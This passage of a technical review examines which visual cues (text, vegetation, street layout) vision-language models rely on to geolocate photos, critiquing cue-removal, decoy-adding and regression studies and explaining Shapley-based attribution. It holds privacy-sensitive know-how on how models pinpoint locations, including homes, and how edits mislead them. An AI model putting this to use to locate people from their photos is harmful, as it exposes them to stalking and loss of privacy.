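| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.70 → 10.05% | 12.57 → 1.18% | 91% |

All seven other models lost a larger share of their correct cities than o3 did. Lucky guesses by o3 therefore can't explain the result, and an edit that misleads o3 generally misleads other models too.

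The Claude figures are harder to interpret because random noise cut Opus 4's country accuracy from 89.08% to 56.57%, but made almost no difference to o3 or GPT-5. Opus may have refused more often, or failed in some other way, when a photo looked altered, so part of its drop after the cue edits may have little to do with geography.

The effect also appears in photos from outside California. On FairLocator, a set of 600 street views from 60 cities, the full procedure lowered city accuracy from 58.02% to 24.08% for o3, from 67.33% to 26.38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 26.87% to 2.11% for GPT-4o. None of the tests on other models or on FairLocator used removal alone, so they add evidence about persuasion but not about reliance.

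### Another GeoCloak, built around small clues

A month earlier, in October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues published an unrelated privacy tool also called *GeoCloak*. It edits each photo repeatedly instead of once. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the clues and guesses the location, a second component chooses and carries out an edit, and Gemini guesses again. The tool is given the true location, and normally stops when Gemini names the wrong country or after 20 rounds. It undoes any edit that alters the main subject or changes the photo too much overall.

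The tool has five kinds of cue edit, and Wu and colleagues give an example of each:

- Replacing text: Polish words in place of Romanian ones on shop signs moved the guess from Chișinău to Warsaw.
- Replacing an object: a Canadian highway sign in place of an American one moved it from Southfield, Michigan, to Windsor, Ontario.
- Erasing an object: clearing the text from a billboard moved it from San José in Costa Rica to San Salvador.
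- Adding a decoy: a small saguaro cactus among rocks moved it from Namibia to Tucson, Arizona.
- Changing a style: giving a background building German instead of Russian neoclassical features moved it from Moscow to Warsaw.

The cactus example shows that an added cue can change the model's guess by itself, because the edit left the original evidence in place. The last example is harder to explain, because the new style was German but the model guessed Poland. The model may have been responding partly to the loss of the Russian features.

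Wu and colleagues tested the tool on a little over 1,000 photos, after excluding those dominated by a world-famous landmark. City accuracy fell from 41.2% to 9.9%, averaged over 11 combinations of model and method. The tool can also add a faint computed pattern to the photo, but this adds little to the effect of the cue edits. On one of the four photo collections, cue edits alone lowered accuracy from 24.1% to 5.1%, the pattern alone lowered it to 15.4%, and the two together lowered it to 4.0%.

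The paper's main claim is that the clues that decide a location tend to be small and easy to overlook, such as a floor sign in Khmer script that places a photo in Cambodia. The results fit this claim but don't test it. The tool prefers clues that score highly for their size and doesn't edit the main subject, and the test doesn't include the landmark photos, where the decisive clue is large. The experiment would therefore mostly edit small clues even if large ones mattered more.

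A more useful way to compare edits is to look at which one finally made Gemini's guess wrong. When only the city became wrong, 37.3% of the successful edits were erasures. When the country became wrong, 16.9% were erasures and 36.5% were text replacements. Wu and colleagues conclude that removing a clue is often enough to hide the city, while hiding the country requires adding conflicting evidence. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' test, in which removal barely affected country accuracy.

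The counting method exaggerates this pattern, however. If an edit moves the guess straight to another country, it counts only as a country-level success, even though the city is now wrong too. Putting Polish text on a Moldovan sign is likely to do this, so replacements are underrepresented in the city figures. The shares also depend on how often the tool tried each edit, so they are not success rates.

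The tool also attributes the final change in the guess to the last edit alone. For a photo from Rabat, it first swapped a Moroccan number plate for a French one, which moved the guess to Casablanca. Two attempts to change a shop sign failed the quality check. Replacing a Moroccan sofa with a European one then moved the guess to Oran, in Algeria. The tool attributes the change of country to the sofa, though replacing the sofa might have had no effect if the Moroccan plate had still been there.

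Wu and colleagues also told five models that a photo might have been altered and that they should ignore suspicious clues. This warning raised city accuracy on the edited photos from 11.1% to 15.9%, still far below the 43.4% the models reached on the originals without a warning. The 4.8-point gain suggests that some edited photos still contained enough evidence for the right answer, but a false cue had been overriding it. For the rest, either the decisive evidence was gone or the models couldn't tell which cue was false. Li, Liu and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible for many photos.

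### Larger edits

Both tools favour small cues. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested large ones. It masked "houses, trees and plants" in DoxBench photos and used Stable Diffusion to repaint them as if the photo came from another region or country. Before the edit, all of GPT-5's usable answers named the right state. Afterwards, 53% named the right state and 93% the right country. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell further, to 27% for the state and 73% for the country.

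Both models usually recognised the country even with the buildings and plants repainted. The size of the drop is less informative, because Wang and colleagues chose photos that the models located especially well, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. They describe the subset as 150 photos, but all the percentages fit a sample of 30. The edit also changes architecture and vegetation together, and it adds new content as well as removing the old.

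Other privacy tools change the whole picture, so their results can't be attributed to any one cue category. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), for example, slightly alters the pixels of every sign, tree and roof at once to disrupt how a model encodes the image.

### How natural the edits look

Volunteers in Xu and colleagues' survey called 85.4% of the edited photos natural, compared with 30.6% of photos with random noise and 2.4% of those with a strong whole-image perturbation. The survey used only the final version of each photo, so it can't show whether adding cues made photos look less natural than removing them did.

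Judging by the automatic quality scores, some of the added cues were probably badly rendered. The median BRISQUE score, where lower is better, was 22.5 for additions and 21.6 for removals, compared with 31.1 for the originals. But the worst tenth of the additions scored 61.4 or higher, about the same as the worst tenth of the noisy photos, while the worst tenth of the removals scored 46.9 or higher. Some of the harm done by added cues may therefore come from poor rendering rather than from convincing false evidence. Scoring geolocation only on the additions that viewers judged natural would help separate the two causes.

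Wu and colleagues had two people compare 100 edited photos with their originals. The edits averaged 4.57 out of 5 for naturalness, against 2.31 and 2.23 for two whole-image perturbations. The raters saw no pairs of identical photos, so it is unclear what score an untouched photo would have received. The ratings also cover only edits that passed the tool's own quality check, which favours cues small enough to change without altering the rest of the scene. Erasures passed 85.6% of the time and text replacements 81.8%, but the computed pattern passed only 13.5% of the time.

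## Comparing photos that contain a cue with photos that do not

Researchers can also study cues without editing photos, by comparing how often models correctly locate photos with and without a given cue. This avoids badly drawn fills and leftover outlines, and one run over a labelled collection gives results for dozens of cues. But photos with shop signs differ from photos without them in many other ways, and any of those differences can cause a gap in accuracy.

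### Accuracy by type of photo in South Korea

Wang, Shao and Kim labelled the KoreaGEO photos by hand for text, greenery, season and other features. For some of these labels, the table gives the share of photos located to within 20 km, averaged over ten models.

| Photos with | Number in the collection | Located within 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 832 | 35.22% |
| No text | 248 | 27.86% |
| Transport signs | 53 | 40.36% |
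| Decorative text | 30 | 32.00% |
| Little greenery (under 20% of the picture) | 446 | 36.52% |
| Much greenery (over 50%) | 101 | 24.26% |
| Urban scenery | 912 | 37.44% |
| Rural scenery | 168 | 13.63% |
| Daylight | 951 | 37.83% |
| Dusk or dawn | 24 | 58.33% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models depend on dense urban structures and that transport signs are especially informative. To make the comparisons fair, they used "balanced downsampling", which seems to mean cutting each group to the size of the smallest. The urban and rural figures fit this, because 13.63% is 229 of 1,680 answers and 37.44% is 629 of 1,680, and 1,680 is ten models times 168 photos. Equal group sizes make the averages similarly precise, but the urban and rural photos may still differ in other ways.

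Seoul could account for most of the 24-point accuracy gap between urban and rural photos. A quarter of the photos come from Seoul, and models often answer "Seoul" when they are unsure. For seven of the models, Wang and colleagues also report accuracy in Seoul alone, which averages 86%. Those models average 35.8% overall, so they must have located only about 19% of the photos from elsewhere. Suppose urban scenery had no effect, but every Seoul photo counted as urban. Seoul would then make up 30% of the urban photos and none of the rural ones. Expected accuracy would be 39% for urban photos and 19% for rural ones, a gap of 20 points. Some Seoul photos probably show wooded hillsides and count as rural, so Seoul's true contribution is likely smaller.

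Wang and colleagues suggest that leftover daylight and lit signs help the models at dusk and dawn. But that group is so small (24 photos) that a few extra photos from central Seoul would also improve its result. They attribute the poor results in winter (28.12%, against 36.84% in summer) to snow hiding cues. However, the collection has 230 winter photos and only 13 snowy ones. Even if the models had located none of those 13, snow would explain less than 2 points of the 9-point gap between winter and summer.

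The differences between kinds of text are also fragile. If each kind was cut to the 30 photos available for decorative text, the gap of under 5 points between transport signs and shop signs (35.61%) amounts to one or two photos.

### Regressions on the models' own descriptions

A regression estimates the contribution of several features at once. In IMAGEO-Bench, Li, Yu and colleagues had each model fill in a form before guessing. The form asked whether the photo was taken indoors or outdoors, whether it mainly showed a street, a building or scenery, whether the setting was urban, suburban, rural or natural, and what landmarks were visible. They turned the answers into yes-or-no variables $x$ and estimated the probability of naming the right city as

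$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Each feature $j$ has a weight $w_j$ in $w$ and multiplies the odds of success by $e^{w_j}$. For example, a hypothetical weight of 0.7 about doubles the odds, which would raise a 42% chance of success to 59%. A second regression predicts the logarithm of the distance error.

Nearly all ten models did better on urban and outdoor photos than on rural, natural and indoor ones. They also did better on street views than on building façades or general scenery. Landmarks helped every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they had little or even negative weight in the regression. Haiku had reported a landmark in 99.67% of photos, compared with 41.77% for the other models, so the regression had almost no photos without a reported landmark for comparison.

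A more serious problem is that the analysis relies on the models' own descriptions. A model that recognises a church is more likely to call it a landmark than one that does not, so the landmark weight may partly reflect whether the model had already recognised the place. Li, Yu and colleagues say they wanted to summarise the features models identify, not to measure the influence of image attributes, and the weights should be read as a summary.

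They also caution that the weights can be affected by collinearity, which means that features vary together, as urban settings and street views do. If two features always appeared in the same photos, the regression's predictions would depend only on the sum of their weights, and the data could not determine how to divide it. The second regression is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$. For a given sum, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, so each feature gets half the sum, even if only one of them affects the outcome.

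Some weights are estimated from very few photos. Li, Yu and colleagues list the indoor–outdoor variable among the two that most influence distance errors on street scenes, and report that Gemini 2.5 Pro does much worse indoors. But Gemini itself labelled only two of those photos as indoor, with five mixed and 6,144 outdoor. KoreaGEO reports the opposite result, with 37.40% of indoor photos located to within 20 km, compared with 33.13% of outdoor ones, though its 73 indoor photos may simply show better-known places.

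The four features together explain at most 17% of the variation in the logarithm of distance error on street scenes. They also predict success only moderately well. For o3, the regression correctly predicted 70.7% of successes and failures, compared with about 58% for always predicting failure. For Llama 4 Maverick, it was right 73.3% of the time, slightly less than the 74% for always predicting failure. Li, Yu and colleagues seem to mistake this 73.3% for Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy at naming cities, which was 25.7%, and suggest that the model relies on shortcuts such as logos.

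### The clues that models mention

Luo and colleagues counted the clues in o3's explanations for 50 Street View photos of people outside homes across the United States. o3 most often mentioned street layout and distinctive features of a property, such as its front yard. The most common broader categories were urban infrastructure and "identification", which includes house numbers, traffic signs and number plates. The categories overlap, since the examples of "street layout" include road signs as well as junctions and slopes.

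They also built a tool that automatically sorts explanations into categories, and applied it to 596 answers by o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about photos from California. The tool produced 102 categories, and the ten most frequent included regional visual styles, architecture, vegetation, number plates, street signs, lighting and rubbish bins.

These counts can't show which clues lead to right answers, because the model named the right metropolitan area in all 596 answers. If number plates were mentioned in 40% of the right answers, they might also be mentioned in 40% of the wrong ones. Common things also get mentioned often. For example, almost every photo of a house taken from the road shows some street layout.

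The wording of the prompt probably affects the counts as well. Li, Yu and colleagues concluded from the most frequent words in o3's explanations that the model makes little use of vegetation, climate or terrain, although "trees" was common. Their form had separate fields for landmarks, text, cultural indicators and spatial context, but none for plants. This may be why vegetation stands out in one study and not in the other.

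### Accuracy by biome

Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?*, compared natural environments on a much larger scale. They asked nine small open-weight models to name the country in three collections: GeoGuessr-50k, with 49,997 Street View screenshots; CityGuessr, with frames from 68,269 YouTube videos; and 50,000 photos from OSV5M, a set of Mapillary street photos. Three models labelled each photo with one of six biomes, such as "a boreal forest or taiga with conifer trees", and the researchers kept only photos on which all three agreed. That left between 15% and 36% of each collection. One of the labellers, Qwen3-VL-4B, was also among the models tested and usually did best or close to it. Its accuracy in two of the collections was:

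| Biome | GeoGuessr-50k | OSV5M |
|---|---|---|
| Temperate | 74.6% | 54.6% |
| Mediterranean | 73.8% | 53.1% |
| Arid | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Tundra | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Boreal | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| Tropical | 43.6% | 19.0% |

Boreal forest photos rank second from last in one collection and first in the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to the countries the photos come from. Tropical photos could be from dozens of similar-looking countries, while boreal ones come from a few northern countries. Tropical photos rank last in both collections, and boreal photos account for most of the change, although the paper describes the order as reversed.

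A weaker model's results support this explanation. On OSV5M's boreal photos, LLaVA-Mistral-7B ranked the right country first only 4.7% of the time, but included it among its five guesses 88.2% of the time. Most of these photos probably come from one or two countries, and the model ranked another country first by default. A model with a different default could score very well without getting any more information from the conifers. Accuracy by biome therefore depends on the mix of countries and each model's default guesses, as well as on what the vegetation reveals.

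All nine models also did better on urban than on rural photos. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the gap was 15 points on GeoGuessr-50k, 27 on CityGuessr and 6 on OSV5M. The supplement to *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* describes a test in which the researchers trained the smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, on 12,116 photos from 20 countries in GeoGuessr-50k. Its accuracy on other photos from the same collection rose by 46 points for rural scenes and by 26 for urban ones. The rural photos evidently contained much information that the model hadn't learned to use, so the gap may not mean that they contain less information than urban ones. Some of the gain may come from learning which countries are common in the collection, since about a fifth of the photos are from the United States.

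### How greenery can help a model and still go with failure

In KoreaGEO, models were 12 points less accurate on very green photos than on photos with little greenery. In the Los Angeles study, removing vegetation changed 7.92% of the adapted CLIP model's answers, while removing text changed only 1.83%. Vegetation appears to hinder geolocation in KoreaGEO but to help more than text does in the Los Angeles study.

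Both can be true, because green photos contain less of everything else. Plants cover more than half of the picture in KoreaGEO's greenest group, which leaves less than half for signs, shops and buildings. Take 100 green photos, of which 20 contain a sign, and 100 bare ones, of which 70 do. Suppose that a model locates 10% of photos with neither trees nor signs, that trees add 5 points and that signs add 30. (All of these numbers are invented.)

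| | With a sign | Without a sign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green photos | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 21 of 100 |
| Bare photos | 28 of 70 (40%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 31 of 100 |

Trees help by 5 points whether or not there is a sign, but the green photos as a whole do 10 points worse. If $t$ is the effect of trees, $s$ the effect of signs, and $p_G$ and $p_B$ the shares of green and bare photos with signs, the gap is

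$$t + s\,(p_G-p_B) = 5 + 30\,(0.2-0.7) = -10.$$

An edit that perfectly removed the trees from the green photos would lower accuracy from 21% to 16%. The removal experiment and the comparison would both be correct, but the experiment measures how much the trees affect accuracy, while the comparison measures how accuracy differs between two groups of photos.

Signs alone probably can't explain KoreaGEO's 12-point gap between the least green and the greenest photos. Accuracy was 7.4 points higher for photos with text than for photos without it, so text would account for only 7.4 points even if all of the least green photos had it and none of the greenest did. A difference in the share of photos from Seoul could easily account for the rest. Accuracy was 86% in Seoul and 19% elsewhere, so the whole gap would appear if, for example, 30% of the least green photos and 12% of the greenest were from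 Seoul.

The way people use vegetation also fits both results. Radu Casapu, the GeoGuessr champion, told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which tend to be consistent across a country, and turns to vegetation and architecture once he has narrowed down the location. If models work in a similar way, trees will help them refine a location suggested by other cues, but a photo that shows little except trees will be hard to locate.

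### What adjustment, matching and balancing can repair

Adjustment means comparing photos that are alike in the other recorded features, then averaging the differences. In the invented example, comparing green photos with bare ones, first among photos with signs and then among photos without, recovers the correct effect of 5 points. KoreaGEO's labels would allow this adjustment for greenery, text and town, but Wang and colleagues analysed each feature separately.

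Adjustment only works for features that somebody has recorded well. If the "sign" label covered both a street name and a sticker on a lamp post, photos with greenery and signs might still have less useful signs than photos with signs but no greenery. Adjustment can also remove part of the effect being measured. For example, a cue may help the model recognise a landmark, and adjusting for whether the model reported the landmark would remove that part of the cue's effect.

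Matching compares each photo that contains the cue with a very similar one that lacks it. Two Street View images of the same corner, taken before and after a shop put up its sign, would share the road, the buildings and usually the trees, so unrecorded differences would mostly cancel out. However, such pairs are rare, and streets where shops change often are not typical streets.

Researchers can avoid some of the problem by balancing the photos they choose. In KoreaGEO, every type of place has the same share of photos from Seoul, so answering "Seoul" helps every type equally. At distances of 100 metres to 1 km, models did best on tourist landmarks and worst on residential areas and natural settings. This comparison is more trustworthy than the one between urban and rural photos because of that balance, but the types still differ in several cues at once. For example, a market has more text,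 more people and fewer trees than a forest.

### Correlated cues in edited photos

Editing the same photo keeps the town, weather and road constant, but it doesn't fully separate one cue from another. Bare branches indicate the season, palms suggest a warm climate, and a row of mature trees along a pavement suggests a residential street. Removing a tree removes all the information it carries, so a change in the model's answer shows that something about the tree mattered, but not whether the model used its species.

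A model can also use the absence of a cue as evidence of location. If it has learned that Pasadena has more trees than Downtown Los Angeles, it may change its guess for a Pasadena photo to Downtown once the trees are removed. Even perfect inpainting would not prevent this, because the model has learned to associate treeless streets with Downtown.

More selective edits could separate some of these effects. Replacing palms with plane trees of the same size would change the climate cue while keeping the street leafy, and removing only the leaves would change the apparent season. The plane trees would also be a cue to location, and the experiment would still need a no-op edit as a control.

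### Where comparisons and removals agree

Comparing photos and removing cues give the closest results for text. In KoreaGEO, accuracy at 20 km was 7.4 points higher for photos with text than for photos without it, and hiding the key text in 120 photos lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. The close match is partly luck, because the removal test used only commercial and recreational places and seven of the ten models. After the edit, the seven models still located 32.7% of the photos, compared with 27.9% for photos that never had text. Photos without text were probably harder for other reasons too, and some text may have survived the edit.

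Number plates are among the ten clue categories that Luo and colleagues found most often, yet removing whole vehicles from Street View images of Los Angeles changed only 1.91% of answers. These results do not necessarily conflict, because plates hardly help within a single city and Google blurs them on Street View. Luo and colleagues used their own photos and gave the models no list of nearby areas to choose from.

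The disagreement over street layout is harder to resolve. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that layout has little effect on predictions, but it appears in o3's output more often than almost any other cue, and scrambling the Los Angeles photos changed between 17% and 46% of the adapted models' answers. The conclusion by Li, Yu and colleagues has the least support of the three findings, because none of the four features in their regressions describes layout. The other two are weak evidence too, since the "street layout" mentions counted for o3 include road signs, and scrambling also cuts objects apart. Comparing junctions of different shapes in the same town, with similar buildings and signs, would test the effect of layout more directly.

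## When one cue stands in for another

Lee and colleagues removed vegetation, sky, vehicles and text from their Los Angeles photos one category at a time. The four switch rates for the LoRA model add up to 17.3%. If the effects added up too, removing all four categories together would lower accuracy by at most 17.3 points, leaving it at 61% or higher.

The loss from removing several cues together could be much larger than single-cue removals suggest. If the trees in a photo are enough for the right answer and the sky is too, the two cues are substitutes. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. The opposite error occurs when a model needs two cues together. Removing either one then loses the answer, so adding the two measured losses counts the same loss twice.

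### Two cues and four accuracies

Suppose every photo in a set contains two cues, A and B, such as text and vegetation. Let $f(AB)$ be the model's accuracy with both cues visible, $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ its accuracy with only that cue visible, and $f(\varnothing)$ its accuracy with neither. The table uses invented numbers to show two extreme cases in which accuracy is 80% with both cues and 20% with neither.

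| | Either cue is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with only A visible | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy with only B visible | 80% | 20% |
| Drop from removing A | 0 points | 60 points |
| Drop from removing B | 0 points | 60 points |
| Drop from removing both | 60 points | 60 points |

In the first case, neither cue seems to matter when only one is removed at a time, although removing both causes a 60-point drop. In the second, the drops from removing each cue alone add up to 120 points, although the largest possible drop is 60.

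The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the 60 points between the cues. Imagine starting with neither cue and adding them one at a time. Each cue gets credit for the rise in accuracy when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Two cues have two orders, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,[f(A)-f(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[f(AB)-f(B)].$$

If either cue is enough, this gives ½(80 − 20) + ½(80 − 80) = 30 points. If the model needs both, it gives ½(20 − 20) + ½(80 − 20) = 30 points. B also gets 30 in each case, so the credits add up to the full 60 points. Because the credits are the same in both cases, nobody could tell from them which case applies.

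The interaction term separates the two:

$$I = f(AB)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between cues A and B is the value of A when B is visible minus the value of A when B is hidden. It is 80 − 80 − 80 + 20 = −60 for the substitutes and 80 − 20 − 20 + 20 = +60 for the cues that work only together. If each cue alone gave 50%, the Shapley values would again be 30, but the interaction would be zero.

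Combining the two formulas shows how far a single removal is off:

$$f(AB)-f(B)=\phi_A+\frac{I}{2},\qquad f(A)-f(\varnothing)=\phi_A-\frac{I}{2}.$$

The left side of the first equation is the drop from removing A, and the left side of the second is the gain from showing A alone. When cues can substitute for each other, removing one understates its contribution, and showing it alone overstates it by the same amount.

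### What the totals can hide

An interaction of zero doesn't rule out substitutes. Suppose a model locates 20 of 100 photos correctly under every edit and always gets another 20 wrong. For 30 of the other 60, either cue is enough, and the remaining 30 need both. Accuracy is then 80% with both cues, 50% with A alone, 50% with B alone and 20% with neither, so the interaction is zero (80 − 50 − 50 + 20). The same four accuracies would result if 30 photos depended only on A and 30 only on B.

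The results for individual photos distinguish the two sets. Removing A causes errors on the same 30 photos as removing B in the first set, but on different photos in the second.

Two cues can also be substitutes at one scale but not another. A Polish shop sign and a Polish number plate may each be enough to identify the country. But the model may need both the street name on the sign and the town code on the plate to find the street, because many towns have a street with that name. The interaction can therefore be negative at 750 km and positive at 1 km.

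When inpainting removed the cue that o3 had named, city accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Xu and colleagues attribute small effects like this to "compensatory cue reweighting", meaning that the model gives the remaining cues more weight after losing a strong one. That may happen, but a model that always weighs cues the same way would also keep its answer if the remaining cues provided enough evidence on their own.

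A model that provides scores, such as CLIP, could be tested to see whether it gives the second cue more weight when the first is hidden. If it does, hiding the second cue lowers the score for the right place more when the first is already gone, whereas fixed weights would make the drop the same in both cases.

### Removing categories in combination

The most complete design hides every possible combination of categories. Six categories, each visible or hidden, give $2^6 = 64$ versions of every photo, including the original. The general formula for the Shapley value of category $i$ among $n$ categories is

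$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other categories and $|S|$ is the number of categories in the set. With six categories, this averages 32 comparisons for each one. The ordinary single removal has a weight of only one sixth, and so does showing the category alone. The other 30 comparisons share the remaining two thirds.

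Testing all 16 combinations of Lee and colleagues' four categories would mean running CLIP on 21,808 images, which takes modest compute. Chat models would take more. With the 172 photos in Xu and colleagues' main test, six categories and five answers per image, the experiment would need 55,040 queries. Generating the edited images would take about 75 hours on one GPU, at 25 seconds per fill. A photo that contains only three of the six categories would need eight versions instead of 64.

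Testing only single categories and pairs cuts the number of versions to 22, including the original. This finds pairs of substitutes but can miss larger groups. If a sign, a number plate and a phone number each identify the country, removing any two of them does not reduce accuracy, because the third remains.

No published experiment appears to have compared a vision-language model's geolocation accuracy when cue categories are hidden separately and when they are hidden together. The SVIA study replaced roads, buildings, people, vehicles and signs all at once, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* repainted buildings and plants together. Because neither study also edited each category alone, their results can't be used to estimate how the cues interact.

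Wu and colleagues' tests of their privacy tool provide enough data to calculate an interaction term, though for two kinds of edit rather than two cues. On one photo collection, cue edits alone lowered city accuracy by 19.0 points and the computed pattern alone lowered it by 8.7. Together they lowered it by 20.1 points, compared with a sum of 27.7. The interaction is therefore +7.6 points, so some photos probably fail under either edit.

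This experiment is imperfect because the full tool chooses between the two kinds of edit instead of applying both to every photo. Also, few answers were still correct after the cue edits, so the full tool had few left to make wrong.

### Shapley values without edited photos

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the only published work that applies Shapley values to geolocation clues. The team collected 861 clues for 310 photos from videos in which people explain step by step how they located a photo, and volunteers checked the clues. For every subset of a photo's clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how good an answer someone could reach from those clues alone. The team used the resulting Shapley values to score other models' explanations, so that mentioning a decisive clue raised the score more than mentioning a minor one.

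Across 16 model set-ups, the correlation between the explanation score and the answer score averaged 0.25 with these weights and 0.22 when every clue counted equally. The weights raised the correlation in 13 of the 16, but a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in answer scores.

Qian and colleagues edited no photos, so the Shapley values describe how informative Gemini rated each clue to be, and a model may have relied on something else. The subset estimates would also give interaction terms, which could show how often human experts' clues can substitute for one another, but the researchers use the estimates only to calculate the Shapley values.

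### Shapley values from a chat model's answers

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, did edit photos, but for general questions about everyday scenes. The method, PixelSHAP, outlines the objects in a photo, hides them in different combinations and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. It needs only the written answers, so it works with closed chat models. It first hides each object alone, then tests a random sample of combinations rather than all of them.

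Each test question concerned one object. PixelSHAP ranked that object first 67.5% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 60.6% for GPT-4o, compared with 37.5% for always picking the most central object. The analysis took about 28 seconds per image for Gemini and 53 for GPT-4o.

These results came from rectangular masks that left neighbouring objects visible. Gemini's success rate fell to 59.6% with masks that followed an object's outline, which leave a silhouette, and to 58.1% with plain rectangles, which also cover neighbouring objects.

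Questions about one object are an easy case, since few other objects can stand in for it. Goldshmidt justifies starting with single removals by citing earlier work on text prompts, where they had a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. That correlation may not hold for street scenes in which several cues can stand in for one another, because single removals can then give 0 points to cues that should get 30.

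Similarity between answers is also a poor measure for geolocation. "Lyon, because of the bakery's sign" and "Lyon, because of the roofs" differ in wording but give the same location. Scoring each answer by its distance from the true location would fix this.

### Removing cues one after another

Cumulative removal hides text first, then text and vehicles, then text, vehicles and vegetation, and so on. Testing six categories in one order requires only six edited versions of each photo, but the measured effect of each cue depends on that order. If cues A and B are substitutes, removing the first has no effect and removing the second causes a 60-point drop, so whichever is removed last appears responsible for the entire drop.

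Removing the categories in reverse order as well would reveal this. Six categories have 720 possible orders. Averaging each category's drop over all of them gives its Shapley value, and averaging over a random sample gives an estimate. Each version should start from the original photo, because errors would accumulate if an already inpainted picture were inpainted again.

Wu and colleagues' tool comes close to this design, since its edits accumulate until Gemini's guess is wrong. It needed a median of two turns to make the city or state wrong and five to make the country wrong. This fits the idea that a photo contains more substitute cues for the country than for the city.

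However, some edits add false cues, and some turns are probably attempts that the tool undid. Changing the guessed country should also take more turns than changing the city, because a guess can move to another city without leaving the country. As Wu and colleagues point out, a wrong guess doesn't mean all the revealing cues are gone.

In a more systematic cumulative test outside geolocation, *AIM-CoT* (2025) masked the image regions that received the most attention in four open-weight vision-language models, increasing the number in steps from 10 to 50. Even with 50 regions masked, average performance on two sets of reasoning questions fell by only 0.73% and 0.55%. The unmasked regions may have contained substitute cues. The models may also have answered partly from the text of the questions, or the regions with the highest attention scores may not have been the ones they relied on.

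Chat models can be very sensitive to masking when a question has only one source of evidence. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 524 questions, each with the evidence in a marked region of the image. Accuracy was 37.0% with that region masked and 59.2% with an equally large region masked elsewhere. For questions about a single small object, the gap was 38.7 points. Masking elsewhere changed accuracy by only about 1 point compared with the original images, so the drop came from losing the evidence. Most street scenes probably fall between this test and the one in *AIM-CoT*.

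The surroundings can also stand in for a removed object. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often confirmed that an object was present after an edit removed it, apparently because the scene made its presence likely. A geolocation model may similarly infer what an erased sign showed from the kind of street around it.

### Keeping only one category

A keep-one experiment hides everything except one category of cue, such as text. It directly tests whether that cue is enough on its own, and it needs only one version of each photo per category, plus one with everything hidden. In the two-cue example, keeping either cue alone would give 80% if the cues are substitutes and 20% if they work only together.

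Experiments on image classifiers provide good evidence that such substitutes exist. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photos into 49 patches. They searched for the smallest groups of patches that alone gave the classifier at least 90% of its original confidence. For 80% of the photos, ten patches or fewer (about a fifth of the picture) were enough. In one photo of a goldfinch, the classifier could confidently identify the bird from any one of three different regions.

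It is less clear how often one cue can stand in for another. Shitole and colleagues report an average of nearly two non-overlapping sufficient regions per photo. Their breakdown suggests about 1.2, since their widest search found only one region in 79% of photos and two or more in about 18%. The search tried only some combinations, so it may have missed other sufficient regions.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the same pattern as the two-cue example. For some photos, a small patch was enough to classify the object, yet removing that patch did not reduce the classifier's confidence.

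Durrieu and colleagues ran the closest test in geolocation, keeping only the pieces of each photo that had most influenced their three-country classifier. But they kept these pieces together, so the test doesn't show whether a car or a road marking alone would have been enough. Their classifier is also not a vision-language model.

A chat model's wrong answer in a keep-one test is weak evidence that the cue was not enough. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) found that models reason differently from isolated regions containing the answer than from a complete scene, because the background helps them interpret what they see. A model shown only a street name on plain grey may fail to use it because it does not recognise the text as a street name.

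Correct answers can also be misleading. In the same study, the model gave 39.3% of its correct answers before it had seen the evidence it was supposed to need. A geolocation model that answers "Seoul" whenever it is unsure would get many Korean photos right with any one cue visible, so it is essential to also test a version with every cue removed.

### When fill covers most of the picture

Joint removal and keep-one tests replace far more of the photo than single removals do, and the extra damage can look like substitution. Suppose that filling A's pixels costs 4 points through artefacts alone, filling B's costs 4, and filling both costs 20. The measured interaction is then

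$$I + 4 + 4 - 20 = I - 12.$$

Two cues that contribute independently would appear to be substitutes, with an interaction of −12. If filling both did exactly 8 points of damage, the damage would cancel out. With a matched random mask for each single removal and for the joint removal, the experimenter could calculate the interaction caused by the damage and subtract it.

Generative fills are a particular problem in keep-one tests, because a diffusion model given only a Polish shop sign may well generate a Polish street around it. Grey or blurred fills avoid this, but they make the picture look even less natural than removing a single cue does.

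One remedy is to give heavily masked images less weight. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, do this for CLIP. Their method treats each patch of the image and each word of the caption as visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. With two cues, the credit for A becomes

$$p\,[f(AB)-f(B)] + (1-p)\,[f(A)-f(\varnothing)].$$

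At $p = 0.7$, the mostly intact images count more. Each cue gets 18 points if either alone is enough and 42 if the model needs both, so the credit now differs between the two cases. But the two credits add up to 36 points in the first case and 84 in the second, instead of the 60 at stake.

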